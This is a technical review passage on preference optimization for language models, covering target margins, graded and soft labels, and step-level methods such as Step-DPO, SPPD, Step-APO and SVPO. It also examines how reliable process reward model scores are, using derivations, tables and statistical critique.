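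The adaptive method, $\gamma$-PO, is also meant to withstand wrong labels, but it lost at least as much as SimPO when Sun and colleagues flipped 20% of the labels for Mistral. The average score fell by 4.3 points with $\gamma$-PO and 3.8 with SimPO, though $\gamma$-PO still scored higher.

The paper explains the method as a form of adaptive label smoothing that smooths ambiguous pairs more. Its theorem matches the values of the two losses but not their gradients. A target margin also never produces the negative coefficients that give smoothing a finite optimum. Finally, the theorem's formula gives a negative amount of smoothing when the model ranks a pair correctly but the method has lowered its margin, which includes many of the ambiguous pairs the explanation is supposed to cover.

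In mathematics, a small gap is also a poor sign that a pair is ambiguous. If the model confidently writes $100 \times 28 = 1400$, the pair that corrects this error may keep a small gap for a long time, even though an answer checker has identified the correct step. $\gamma$-PO would then weaken the training signal from a pair that the model most needs to learn. In DPO every gap starts at zero, so $\gamma$-PO can't distinguish pairs at the start of training.

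### Comparing one preference with another

Annotators often agree on which answer is better but disagree about scores. Chittepu and colleagues therefore ask a simpler question: of two preferences, which is stronger? Their method, DPO-PoP (for "preference over preference"), uses the implicit reward gap of the weaker pair as the target margin for the stronger one:

$$-\log\sigma\big(\Delta_{\text{strong}} - \text{clip}(\Delta_{\text{weak}})\big)$$

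Training treats the second term as a constant, because otherwise the model could reduce the loss by reversing the weaker preference. A slowly updated copy of the model computes the margin, which is then clipped to between zero and a fixed maximum. The loss was unstable without these precautions.

There are two ways to choose the comparisons. Iterative sampling makes every preference the stronger of two equally often. Random sampling draws two preferences and trains on the stronger one, so a preference at the 90th percentile of strength appears about nine times as often as one at the 10th.

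The experiments used a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and general chat data with known scores. Ranking accuracy is the share of held-out pairs in which the preferred answer has the higher implicit reward. The win rate is measured against plain DPO, with a reward model as judge.

| Training | Ranking accuracy | Win rate against DPO | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 71.2 | – | 11.7 |
| Fixed margin of 1 | 71.2 | 54.9 | 11.7 |
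| Score difference as margin | 71.9 | 61.3 | 12.4 |
| Score difference as weight | 72.1 | 53.7 | 11.0 |
| DPO-PoP, iterative | 80.0 | 57.8 | 12.3 |
| DPO-PoP, random | 71.1 | 62.4 | 14.2 |

The third and fourth rows are a rare direct comparison of two uses of the same scores. Using the score difference as a margin improved the generated text much more than using it as a weight. This result may not hold in other settings. Chittepu and colleagues cite an experiment by Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) on training separate reward models, in which weighting worked better.

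Ranking accuracy was a poor guide to the quality of generated text. Iterative sampling raised accuracy by almost nine points, yet random sampling produced better answers. The iterative model ranked more of the close pairs correctly but did worse on the clear ones. It also scored only 69.8% on the reasoning part of RewardBench, a test of how well models rank answers, compared with 75.9% for plain DPO. How well a model separates held-out pairs may therefore be a poor measure of step-level training, though the Step-DPO experiments partly relied on it.

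In a more realistic test, GPT-4.1-mini compared preferences drawn from a set of 5,000. Random sampling won 62.2% of comparisons against plain DPO, and score-based margins won 56.9%. On AlpacaEval 2, the difference between the two was within the error bars.

### Should close pairs count for more or less?

$\gamma$-PO and random sampling both shift training towards clear preferences. Rho's Margin Adaptive DPO shifts it the other way. It first trains a reward model to estimate the score difference $d$ for each pair, then multiplies the pair's DPO loss by

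$$w = \frac{\sigma(c\,d)}{\sigma(d)}$$

Here $c$ is a factor (no longer the gradient coefficient) that is above 1 for small differences and below 1 for large ones.

The formula is easiest to understand if labels are random. Under the Bradley-Terry model, annotators choose the better text with probability $\sigma(d)$ and the worse one with probability $\sigma(-d)$. Multiplying these by the weights gives $\sigma(cd)$ and $\sigma(-cd)$, as if the pair had a soft label of $\sigma(cd)$. The optimal gap is therefore $cd$, which is wider than $d$ for close pairs and narrower for clear ones. With an answer checker, reversed labels never occur, so there is no finite optimal gap and only the weights remain.

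Rho tested the method on summaries of Reddit posts with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. A language model compared 1,000 pairs of summaries in both orders, and a win counted only if both verdicts agreed. The method's wins exceeded its losses by 31 to 35 percentage points against plain DPO, depending on the sampling temperature, and by 2 to 11 points against $\beta$-DPO, which adjusts $\beta$ for each batch.

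An ablation then tested the two halves of the method separately. Plain DPO had a net win rate of 42–45% against the untrained model. Reducing the weight of clear pairs raised this to 48–52%, and changing only the weights of close pairs raised it to 80–83%. Rho concludes that learning aggressively from close pairs is the most important factor.

The half of the method meant to amplify close pairs may also help by giving little weight to many pairs whose labels look wrong. With $c$ near 4, the maximum in one of the paper's experiments, the weight is 1.4 when the reward model agrees with the label and $d$ is 0.5, which is close to the weight's maximum. When the reward model disagrees with the label, $d$ is negative, and the weight falls to 0.32 at $d = -0.5$ and 0.07 at $d = -1$. The ablation doesn't separate the gains from these two effects.

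These methods may conflict less than they seem to. A model can learn a fine distinction from a close pair if the label is right, but the label is also more likely to be wrong. Rho's reward model helps to separate the two cases, whereas $\gamma$-PO uses only the model's own gap. In mathematics, the case for keeping close pairs is stronger when there is a reliable way to check which step is correct than when there are only noisy estimates of step values.

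### Graded preferences in mathematics and code

*Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* applies graded scores to reasoning. A model solves each of 450 mathematics problems with eight different strategies, such as working backwards or checking numerically. A language model scores every solution between 0 and 1 for correctness, efficiency and coherence. A solution with sound reasoning but a small arithmetic slip gets about 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed one gets about 0.2.

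Training has two phases. The first pairs the best strategy for each problem with each of the others. The second pairs better and worse solutions that use the same strategy. Many of these pairs contain a solution before and after the model repaired its own errors. The second phase also includes pairs with a score difference below 0.15, to teach fine distinctions. The paper gives their share as 25% in one place and 42.9% in another, so it isn't clear how strongly this phase favours them.

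The scores determine which pairs are used for training, but the stated loss is ordinary DPO with hard labels. This conflicts with the paper's main theoretical result, that the optimal implicit reward gap equals the score difference $d$. That result would hold with soft labels of $\sigma(d)$, but not with hard ones. The paper reports a close linear relationship between implicit rewards and scores ($R^2 = 0.97$), but a straight line can have any slope, so this does not show that the reward gaps equal the score differences.

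The table gives accuracies for an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model on two of the test sets.

| Training | DeepMath | HARDMath2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.2 | 42.1 |
| DPO with binary labels | 65.3 | 43.2 |
| Step-DPO | 66.8 | 44.3 |
| Continuous-Utility DPO | 69.8 | 48.7 |
| Continuous-Utility DPO, then Step-DPO | 71.9 | 51.2 |

Each test set has only 150 problems, so the standard error of a difference is about 5 points if the errors are independent and about 4 if their correlation is 0.5. None of the leads over DPO or Step-DPO in the table is convincing by itself. But the method led binary DPO by 4.5 to 5.5 points in all six comparisons on these two sets, with three models, and led Step-DPO in all 21 comparisons across seven models and three sets. These comparisons share the same test problems, so they are weaker evidence than the same number of independent comparisons would be.

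The gains also have possible causes besides graded scores, such as the choice of strategy and the repaired solutions. A comparison at different data sizes showed a smaller benefit. With a quarter of the second-phase data, binary DPO was about a point better than the graded method at ranking held-out pairs with all three models tested. With all the data, the graded method led by 2.2 to 2.5 points.

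*Beyond Pairs* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses grades to decide which comparisons to make. Its method, GraphDPO, samples eight solutions per problem and sorts them into layers by result. It compares each solution with all those in lower layers at once, but not with others in the same layer. This avoids the problem of near-ties without using a margin or a soft label.

With a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, GraphDPO reached 87.4% on MATH500, compared with 82.7% for DPO on the best and worst of the same eight solutions. The gain comes from using more of the samples and from the different loss. It doesn't show whether graded preferences help, because the mathematical answers were either right or wrong, which gave only two layers.

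Programming is a better test, because the fraction of unit tests that a program passes gives a natural grade. On APPS, a set of programming problems, GraphDPO scored 72.9% against 68.4% for DPO. Even there, the untrained model's samples formed three or more layers on only 17.8% of problems, so most of the training signal was still binary.

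## Margins set by the difference in value between two steps

An unfinished mathematical solution can be graded by its value, much as a finished program can be graded by the fraction of unit tests it passes. The difference in value between two candidate next steps measures how much better one is than the other. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *CPL*, use this difference as the target margin in a method called Step-APO (step-level advantage preference optimization). Yi and colleagues do the same in SPPD, which they describe as process preference learning with a dynamic value margin.

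Both papers derive the margin from reinforcement learning theory instead of choosing it by hand. The algebra is short and correct, but one of its assumptions conflicts with how both methods label their pairs.

### From the Bellman equation to the loss

Both papers apply the earlier argument about token credit to whole steps, so $s$ is now the problem and the steps so far, $a$ the next step and $s'$ the text with that step added. The Bellman equation, a basic identity of reinforcement learning, splits the total reward expected from a step into its immediate reward $r(s,a)$ and the reward still to come:

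$$Q^*(s,a) = r(s,a) + V^*(s')$$

As before, $V^*$ assumes that the optimal model finishes the solution. It is zero once no steps remain. The optimal model under the KL penalty is

$$\pi^*(a \mid s) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)\, e^{(Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s))/\beta}$$

Taking the logarithm and substituting the Bellman equation gives the immediate reward:

$$r(s,a) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)} - \big[V^*(s') - V^*(s)\big]$$

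This is the identity from the argument about token credit, rearranged. Next, both papers assume that preferences between steps follow the Bradley-Terry model, with the immediate reward as the hidden reward:

$$P(a_w \succ a_l \mid s) = \sigma\big(r(s,a_w) - r(s,a_l)\big)$$

Both steps follow the same text, so $V^*(s)$ cancels. With the model in training in place of $\pi^*$, the loss for one pair is

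$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma(\Delta - m), \qquad m = V^*(s'_w) - V^*(s'_l)$$

where $\Delta$ is the implicit reward gap between the two steps. This is the Step-DPO loss with the value gap as target margin. Yi and colleagues also multiply the margin by a scale factor $\gamma$ and use a PRM's scores as estimates of $V^*$. Wang and colleagues take their estimates from a tree search.

In their February 2025 preprint, Yi and colleagues reverse the two value terms in the formula for $r(s,a)$, in both the lemma and its proof. That formula would lead to the loss $-\log\sigma(\Delta + m)$, which weakens the gradient on the pairs with the largest value gaps. The loss given in the preprint still has the right sign, and the version published at EMNLP later that year corrects the lemma.

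### The margin in the running example

SPPD gets its pairs from a tree of partial solutions. For each of 10,000 training problems from GSM8K and MATH, the model samples two candidate steps wherever the tree branches, so both candidates share a prefix. The PRM then scores every step.

The two candidate sixth steps for $64^2 - 36^2$ scored 0.934 and 0.258, a value gap of 0.676. With $\gamma = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the gradient coefficient at the start of training, when $\Delta$ is zero, is $\sigma(0.676) = 0.66$, compared with 0.50 without a margin. The coefficient falls to 0.12 when the two log-ratios differ by 26.8, compared with 20 without a margin.

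To reduce noise, Yi and colleagues keep only pairs whose scores differ by more than 0.5. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so with $\gamma = 1$ every margin lies between 0.5 and 1, and every starting coefficient lies between 0.62 and 0.73. The clearest preference therefore starts with a coefficient only 17% larger than that of the weakest. This difference grows as the model learns both pairs, but never exceeds 65%.

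The dynamic margin is therefore close to a fixed one. A fixed margin of 0.75 would start every pair at 0.68. The filter has already removed the pairs that a dynamic margin would treat most differently, such as two steps with a value gap of 0.1, which would start at 0.52.

### What the labels measure

The assumption that preference depends on immediate reward is a problem in mathematics, where an answer checker rewards only the final answer and every earlier step has an immediate reward of zero. The preference model then predicts that a judge comparing two intermediate steps will choose each half the time, even if one leads to the answer and the other ruins the solution. But in SPPD's data, the step with the higher score is always preferred. Step-APO also labels steps by their estimated value.

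Researchers had already raised this objection about robots and games. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) compares two short clips of a fast car near a brick wall. In the first, the car is about to crash but has not yet hit anything. In the second, it escapes with a scrape. The first clip has the higher total reward because the crash happens after the clip ends.

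*Contrastive Preference Learning* (Hejna, Rafailov et al., 2023) describes a case even closer to mathematics. If only reaching a goal earns a reward, two paths that have not reached it earn the same reward, even if one is heading towards the goal and the other away from it. A sound step and a mistake in the middle of a solution differ in the same way.

Both papers propose that preferences follow regret instead, meaning how far a piece of behaviour falls short of the best possible. Regret is the negative of the total advantage under the optimal model, written $A^*$. For two single steps after the same prefix, the preference model becomes

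$$P(a_w \succ a_l \mid s) = \sigma\big(A^*(s,a_w) - A^*(s,a_l)\big)$$

As with token credit, this advantage is the implicit reward, $\beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) uses the same identity. The difference in advantage is therefore $\Delta$, and the loss is $-\log\sigma(\Delta)$, which is plain Step-DPO with no margin.

Hejna and colleagues derive this loss for sequences of any length and show that ordinary DPO is a special case. They tested a similar loss, without a reference model, on simulated robot tasks, and in one comparison it beat earlier methods on five of six. They computed the labels from an expert model's advantages, so the data fitted the method's assumption.

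Knox and colleagues note that the two accounts of preference coincide when both sequences start from the same point and run to the end, provided that each action has only one possible outcome. Complete solutions to the same problem meet these conditions, so DPO on whole solutions does not require a choice between the accounts. They differ only when a comparison stops partway, as it does in step-level training.

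Knox and colleagues also found that, in a grid-world delivery game, regret predicted people's choices better than summed reward did. That finding matters less for Step-APO and SPPD, because their labels come from scores rather than people's choices. The advantage model correctly predicts which step is preferred, but it also predicts some noise that the labels don't have. With a value gap of 0.676, it predicts that the better step will win 66% of the time, but in the training data that step always wins.

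The Step-APO paper uses immediate rewards in its preference model but later describes the margin as the difference in advantage between the two steps. If the preference model used that difference instead, the margin would disappear from the loss.

The labels would make sense if each step earned its own reward for quality, but $V^*$ would then have to be the total of all future step rewards. SPPD uses the same PRM score to decide which step wins and to estimate $V^*$.

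Final steps cause a further mismatch. Suppose the preferred step finishes the solution correctly and the rejected one leaves a partial solution with a value of 0.3. In the derivation, the correct answer counts as immediate reward and a finished solution has a value of zero, so the margin is $0 - 0.3 = -0.3$. A PRM would score the steps at about 1 and 0.3, for a margin of about $+0.7$. When both steps are final, the derived margin is zero, but Wang and colleagues start from a value gap of 2, the largest possible on their scale, and multiply it by 0.3 to bring it closer to the other gaps.

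### Where training should stop

The value gap does have a precise role in this theory. Under the optimal model, each step's implicit reward equals its advantage. If neither step earns an immediate reward, subtracting one advantage from the other gives

$$\Delta^* = V^*(s'_w) - V^*(s'_l)$$

The value gap is therefore the implicit reward gap that the optimal model would have. A loss meant to produce the optimal model should stop widening $\Delta$ once it reaches the value gap. The margin loss would stop there if half the labels favoured each step, as the immediate-reward model predicts for intermediate steps. All the information about which step is better would then come from the margin. With hard labels, training keeps widening $\Delta$ past the value gap, as it would past any target margin.

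For instance, suppose training continues until every coefficient has fallen to 0.1. The implicit reward gap is then $m + 2.2$ for every pair, so pairs with value gaps of 0.2 and 0.9 end with reward gaps of 2.4 and 3.1. The margin keeps the reward gaps in the right order and the right distance apart, but both exceed the value gaps by the same large constant.

Chen, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Step-level Value Preference Optimization for Mathematical Reasoning*, propose a loss that does stop near the value gap. Their method, SVPO, adds a small value head to the language model, a single layer that estimates the value of the text so far on a scale from $-1$ to 1. Let $D$ be the value head's estimate for the preferred step minus its estimate for the rejected step. The loss is

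$$-\log\sigma(\Delta) + \max(0,\; h - D) + (\Delta - D)^2$$

The first term is the Step-DPO loss. The second trains the value head to separate its estimates for the two steps by at least $h$, so the fixed margin applies to the value estimates and not to the implicit rewards. The third moves $\Delta$ towards $D$, which is treated as a constant in that term.

The next table compares the coefficients on a pair with a value gap of 0.676. It includes a soft label of $\sigma(0.676) = 0.66$, whose optimum would also be at the value gap.

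| Gap $\Delta$ | Step-DPO | Value gap as margin | Value gap as soft label | SVPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.16 | 1.85 |
| 0.676 | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.34 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.42 | −0.07 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.21 | −0.22 | −2.53 |

SVPO's coefficient reaches zero at a gap of about 0.83. This is slightly larger than the value gap because the Step-DPO term still pushes the steps apart. At larger gaps, the squared term pulls them back together.

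Stopping at the value gap is only right if the estimates measure $V^*$, which describes the optimal model. PRM scores and search estimates are closer to the success rate of an existing model, and the two can differ greatly. If a correct final answer earns a reward of 1 and the reference model completes a partial solution correctly with probability $p$, then

$$V^* = \beta \log\big(1 - p + p\,e^{1/\beta}\big)$$

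With $\beta$ at 0.1, success rates of 0.9 and 0.1 give values of 0.99 and 0.77. The gap is only 0.22 because, at this small $\beta$, the optimal model would almost always succeed from either partial solution. The optimal model multiplies the odds between the two steps by $e^{2.2} \approx 9$, the ratio of the success rates. A loss minimised at the raw difference in success rates, 0.8, would multiply them by about 3,000. The earlier theorem on advantage-weighted learning gave the same figure, but it used advantages under a fixed completing model and so described a different optimum. By this standard, differences in success rates are far too large to serve as margins at $\beta = 0.1$.

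Even a loss that stopped at the right gap could still allow likelihood displacement. Hejna and colleagues illustrate this with two actions that win equally often and a third that never appears in the data. A model that gives the first two a probability of 0.5 each has the same loss as one that gives them 0.1 each and the unseen action 0.8. They multiply the rejected side of the comparison by a factor below one, so the loss falls when both actions in the data become more likely. Neither Step-APO nor SPPD includes such a factor.

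### Does reward shaping justify the scale factor?

Yi and colleagues justify the scale factor $\gamma$ by the invariance of reward shaping. Take any function $\Phi$ of the text so far, called a potential, and define a new reward:

$$r'(s,a) = r(s,a) + \Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

If every finished solution has a potential of zero, the added terms cancel between two whole solutions to the same problem, as the values did in the argument about token credit. The new reward therefore leaves the preference between them unchanged, and it has the same optimal model. Yi and colleagues argue that scaling the value function by $\gamma$ only changes the potential, so the result is an equivalent reward. (Their corrected lemma implies a potential of $-V^*$, but the paper still gives it as $V^*$. Either sign is a valid potential.)

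The cancellation fails for single steps. After a shared prefix, $\Phi(s)$ cancels, but the potentials after the two steps do not:

$$r'(s,a_w) - r'(s,a_l) = r(s,a_w) - r(s,a_l) + \Phi(s'_w) - \Phi(s'_l)$$

Two rewards with the same optimal model can therefore predict different preferences between steps. Training instead fits a model to fixed labels, so changing $\gamma$ changes the resulting model. If the labels were split evenly between the two steps in the running example, training would settle at an implicit reward gap of 0 with $\gamma = 0$, 0.676 with $\gamma = 1$ and 1.352 with $\gamma = 2$.

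In effect, $\gamma$ determines the preference model, with preferences following the immediate reward at $\gamma = 1$ and the advantage at $\gamma = 0$. The last column below gives the share of labels that would favour the better step if the loss were correct and the optimal implicit reward gap were 0.676.

| $\gamma$ | Margin | Starting coefficient | Labels favouring the better step |
|---|---|---|---|
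| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 66% |
| 0.5 | 0.34 | 0.58 | 58% |
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.66 | 50% |
| 2 | 1.35 | 0.79 | 34% |
| 5 | 3.38 | 0.97 | 6% |

When $\gamma > 1$, the loss is suited to labels from a judge who usually prefers the worse step. Since the better-scoring step wins every comparison in SPPD's data, $\gamma = 0$ comes closest to describing the labels. Positive values may still improve training, but reward shaping doesn't explain why, so $\gamma$ is best treated as a setting to tune.

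Yi and colleagues also prove that an offline loss closely related to theirs has the same gradient as online policy-gradient training, a form of reinforcement learning. The proof requires the reward to be the probability of a sequence of choices under the reference model divided by its probability under the model in training. This ratio is the usual correction for learning from another model's samples, and it does not depend on whether the answer is right. The same argument would work for almost any loss that raises the probability of stored choices, so the theorem does not show that SPPD shares the benefits of online training.

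### SPPD's ablation

Yi and colleagues compared value margins with a fixed margin and with no margin. The last two columns show the differences in accuracy as numbers of test problems.

| Model and test set | No margin | Fixed margin | Value margin | Lead over none | Lead over fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | 69.6 | 70.1 | 71.0 | 7 | 4 or 5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH500 | 48.8 | 49.2 | 51.2 | 12 | 10 |
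| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM8K | 89.4 | 89.5 | 89.8 | 5 | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 83.2 | 83.5 | 84.8 | 21 | 17 |

(The fixed-margin score for Qwen on GSM8K comes from the preprint, which gives 89.49. The EMNLP version prints 89.4.)

The value margin comes first in all four rows, but no lead is convincing by itself. On MATH500, the standard error of a difference is 10 or 11 problems if the two models' results correlate at 0.5, and about 15 if they are independent. The 21-problem lead on GSM8K is 1.1 to 1.6 standard errors. A fixed margin gained only two or three problems over no margin on MATH500.

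The choice of scale factor weakens the evidence further. Yi and colleagues chose $\gamma$ from 0.1, 0.5, 1, 2 and 5, and they report this sweep on the same two benchmarks. If the five settings were equally good and their scores had a correlation of 0.5, the best would still score about 1.7 points above the average on MATH500 by luck, which is close to the whole effect of the margin.

In the sweep, accuracy fell when $\gamma$ was very small or very large. Values near 1 beat the fixed margin with all three models tested, though the differences on GSM8K were slight. At $\gamma = 0.1$, the starting coefficient in the running example is 0.52, so the method is almost plain Step-DPO. At $\gamma = 5$, it is 0.97, and the pair's gradient stays near full strength for much longer. Accuracy would be expected to peak between these extremes with any margin of a useful size, whether or not the margin followed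 the value gap.

A margin may also help simply by making the updates larger. Yi and colleagues trained this phase with stochastic gradient descent, where the size of an update is proportional to the coefficient. With $\gamma = 1$, the first updates are 24% to 46% larger than without a margin, which is similar to raising the learning rate. A fixed margin equal to the average value gap would control for this, but the paper does not give the size of the fixed margin it used.

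Most of SPPD's total gain comes before the margin is added. The Qwen model started at 60.0% on MATH500, reached 64.4% after supervised training on its own best-scoring solutions, and reached 68.2% after DPO on whole solutions. Step-DPO without a margin added 1.4 points, and the value margin added another 1.4. A second round of sampling and step-level training raised accuracy to 72.2%.

Two other comparisons in the paper probably overstate SPPD's advantage. When each model answered by majority vote over 64 solutions, SPPD led the Qwen model trained without a margin by 12.2 points on MATH500. But voting lowered that model's accuracy from 69.6% to 64.2%, while raising the accuracy of every other model in the ablation. Its GSM8K score after voting, 82.3%, is also identical to that of the untrained model, so both of its voting scores are probably mistakes.

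The paper also compares SPPD with the online reinforcement learning algorithms PPO and GRPO. For Llama, the comparison table lists SPPD at 58.2% on MATH500, close to PPO at 57.9% and GRPO at 58.4%. Elsewhere in the paper, 58.2% is SPPD's score with majority voting, and its single-solution score is 51.2%. If the PPO and GRPO figures come from single solutions, SPPD is about seven points behind. The table also gives SPPD's average over three test sets as 69.2%, but the three scores average 62.9%, almost the same as the averages for PPO and GRPO.

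### Results for SVPO and Step-APO

Chen and colleagues tested SVPO on a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeekMath model that could run Python code. They labelled the step pairs by tree search. Removing the squared term, which pulls the implicit reward gap towards the value gap, lowered accuracy from 59.5% to 58.3% on MATH and from 81.7% to 80.2% on GSM8K. The model solved 60 fewer problems on MATH and about 20 fewer on GSM8K, and each drop is between 1.0 and 1.7 standard errors. Scores also fell on two harder test sets.

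The squared term may help by limiting overfitting. Chen and colleagues found that the language model's implicit rewards ranked the training pairs very well but did poorly on pairs from new problems, while the value head was more consistent. With hard labels, the loss keeps falling as the gaps on the training pairs widen, and the squared term counteracts this. Using the value head to guide search on new problems raised accuracy on MATH to 67.2%, a much larger gain than the squared term gave.

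Step-APO has the strongest experimental result. Wang and colleagues had a DeepSeekMath model write a plan one step at a time, then give the full solution as the last step. A tree search estimated the value of each partial plan, where a positive value suggests a correct final answer and a negative value a wrong one. Each training pair contained a step with a positive value and an alternative with a negative value. They then trained one model with Step-DPO and another with Step-APO on data from the same search.

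The test sets included HumanEval (programming problems) and GPQA (difficult science questions). The standard errors treat the two models' results as independent.

| Test set | Problems | Step-DPO | Step-APO | Lead in points | Lead in problems | Standard error in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 5,000 | 37.89 | 40.56 | 2.67 | 134 | 1.0 |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 69.83 | 71.06 | 1.23 | 16 | 1.8 |
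| HumanEval | 164 | 42.68 | 48.78 | 6.10 | 10 | 5.5 |
| ARC-Challenge | 1,172 | 54.44 | 55.55 | 1.11 | 13 | 2.1 |
| GPQA | 198 | 25.25 | 31.31 | 6.06 | 12 | 4.5 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 6,511 | 59.44 | 60.18 | 0.74 | 48 | 0.9 |
| MMLU, science and mathematics | 3,130 | 54.68 | 55.15 | 0.47 | 15 | 1.3 |

Step-APO's lead on MATH is 2.7 standard errors, or 3.9 if the results have a correlation of 0.5, so the choice of test problems probably doesn't explain it. Step-APO also leads on the other six test sets, though its large leads on HumanEval and GPQA amount to only 10 and 12 problems. Repeated training runs would show how much of the lead on MATH is due to chance in training.

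Adding the margin helped, but the experiment does not show that the margin needed to follow the value gap, because Wang and colleagues did not test a fixed margin. The gaps between plan steps averaged 0.6 to 0.8, and the gap between a correct and an incorrect final solution was 0.6 after scaling. Many pairs may therefore have had similar margins, with starting coefficients of about 0.65 to 0.69. Training on the same pairs with a fixed margin of 0.7 would separate the benefit of the value estimates from the benefit of having a margin.

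## Errors in step scores, costs, and what the comparisons show

Step-level methods depend on a score or judgement for each step, and the harm from an error depends on the method. In Step-DPO, a wrong judgement can flip a pair, so that training raises the probability of the wrong step and lowers that of the right one. In the weighting method of Xu and colleagues, a wrong score only misplaces some weight, because the final answer still determines whether training raises or lowers a solution's probability. In the earlier example of a rejected solution with three correct steps and two bad ones, if the PRM scores the first bad step at 0.9 instead of 0.2, the step's weight falls from 0.24 to 0.18, but training still lowers its probability.

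Lin and colleagues' Step-KTO falls between the two. If the judge accepts an incorrect step in a failed solution, the step gets no push when it should get a downward one. In a successful solution, it gets an upward push when it should get none.

A value margin increases the harm from a flipped pair. Suppose the PRM had swapped its scores for the two sixth steps in the running example, giving 0.934 to the wrong step, which ends in 1400, and 0.258 to the correct one. Training would then favour the wrong step with a margin of 0.676. The table shows the coefficient on this pair when $\beta$ is 0.1 and $\Delta$ is the implicit reward gap in favour of the wrong step.

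| Gap $\Delta$ in favour of 1400 | No margin | Value margin |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.21 |

The margin matters most once the model has started to learn the mistake. At a gap of 2, it makes the push towards 1400 nearly 80% stronger.

Most datasets also contain other pairs that label the same arithmetic correctly. Suppose nine of every ten similar pairs are labelled correctly and the tenth is flipped. Without a margin, the pushes balance when the gap in favour of the right step is $\log 9 \approx 2.2$. With a margin of 0.676 on every pair, they balance at about 2.8, so the margin widens the gap in favour of the right step. Scattered errors therefore do limited damage, with or without a margin. A PRM that makes the same mistake every time is more dangerous, because every similar pair then pushes the wrong way.

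### How reliable are the scores?

Current PRMs make many systematic mistakes of this kind. Agrawal and colleagues compared several PRMs on PRMBench, which tests whether models can judge individual reasoning steps, and retrained Qwen-PRM-7B with their own method, PRISM.

| Model | Correct steps recognised | Incorrect steps recognised |
|---|---|---|
| ReasonEval-7B | 96% | 21% |
| Qwen-PRM-7B | 95% | 31% |
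| ThinkPRM-7B | 83% | 51% |
| GPT-4o | 83% | 58% |
| GenPRM-7B | 52% | 74% |
| Qwen-PRM-7B after PRISM | 87% | 53% |

PRISM trains the PRM to score a correct step above an incorrect one after the same prefix. About 26,000 of these pairs come from human labels. PRISM raises the total to about 220,000 by taking a later step from the same solution and treating it as a wrong next step, because it comes too early. A true statement therefore counts as an error if it skips a line of working, so the PRM may learn to penalise valid shortcuts.

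Agrawal and colleagues argue that accepting bad steps is much worse than rejecting good ones. They prove this for choosing the best of many solutions with a reward model that only accepts or rejects. If a fraction $p$ of the solutions are right and the model accepts a fraction $\alpha$ of the wrong ones, then accuracy can never exceed

$$\frac{p}{p + (1-p)\alpha}$$

however many solutions there are. With $p = 0.5$ and $\alpha = 0.69$, the limit is 59%. Rejecting good solutions only means that more samples are needed. The argument does not carry over to DPO, where a correct step with a low score can become the rejected half of a pair.

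The accuracies above give a rough idea of how PRM errors affect step pairs. Suppose that a pair enters the dataset only if the PRM accepts one step and rejects the other, and that the PRM's errors on the two steps are independent.

| Candidate steps | Result | Qwen-PRM-7B | After PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| One right, one wrong | Prefers the right one | 29% | 46% |
| One right, one wrong | Prefers the wrong one | 3% | 6% |
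| Both right | Prefers one of them | 9% | 22% |
| Both wrong | Prefers one of them | 43% | 50% |

Qwen-PRM-7B misses 69% of incorrect steps, but it ranks the wrong step above the correct one in only about one in ten of the surviving right-wrong pairs. Most of its mistakes produce ties, which never enter the dataset. Pairs in which both steps are wrong are a larger problem, because the PRM often scores one higher and training then reinforces an error. This will happen most on hard problems, where the model seldom writes a correct step. PRISM keeps more of the useful pairs, but by this estimate it doesn't reduce the share of faulty ones.

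Finding the exact location of the first error, as ProcessBench requires, is also difficult. The best of the three PRMs compared on it earlier, the one trained on human labels, had an average F1 of 56.5. If its accuracy were the same on flawed and flawless solutions, it would be only about 57% on each. At that accuracy, a pipeline like Step-DPO's would often cut the solution at the wrong step.

Yi and colleagues report better figures for the PRM used in SPPD, but on the easier task of predicting whether a solution's final answer is correct. They scored 545,990 solutions from Qwen2.5-7B and treated a score above 0.5 as a prediction that the answer was correct.

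| Score used for the whole solution | Right answers recognised | Wrong answers recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome score | 90.8% | 87.0% |
| Average over steps | 92.0% | 69.6% |
| Lowest step score | 70.5% | 92.5% |

The last row means that 29.5% of the successful solutions contain at least one step that the PRM scored at 0.5 or below. Some of those steps may be real errors that did not affect the answer. If all of them were false alarms, and they occurred independently across ten-step solutions, the PRM would wrongly reject about 3% of steps. The PRM usually found something wrong in a failed solution (92.5%), but this figure does not show whether it found the right step. SPPD's main training phase compares two steps that follow the same prefix, and none of these figures measures how often the PRM ranks such a pair correctly.

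### Filtering by score gap

SPPD keeps only pairs whose scores differ by more than 0.5, which removes many flipped pairs. To see how many, suppose each score has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.2.

| True difference | Flipped before the filter | Pairs that survive | Flipped among survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 36% | 10% | 18% |
| 0.3 | 14% | 24% | 1% |
| 0.7 | 0.7% | 76% | almost none |

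The filter works well here because the errors are random, but it also distorts the margins. A pair with a true difference of 0.1 passes only if noise raises the measured difference above 0.5, which makes its margin more than five times the true value. Few doubtful pairs pass the filter, but the model trains on those few as though they were clear.

Filtering by margin does nothing about the PRM's confident mistakes, and it removes some of the most useful examples. If the PRM scores a plausible but wrong step at 0.8, a correct step can score at most 0.2 higher, so the filter drops the pair. The model never learns to avoid the errors that its PRM fails to detect. PRISM's training has a similar limitation, because it drops pairs in which the existing PRM scores the incorrect step higher, on the grounds that they are too difficult to learn from reliably.

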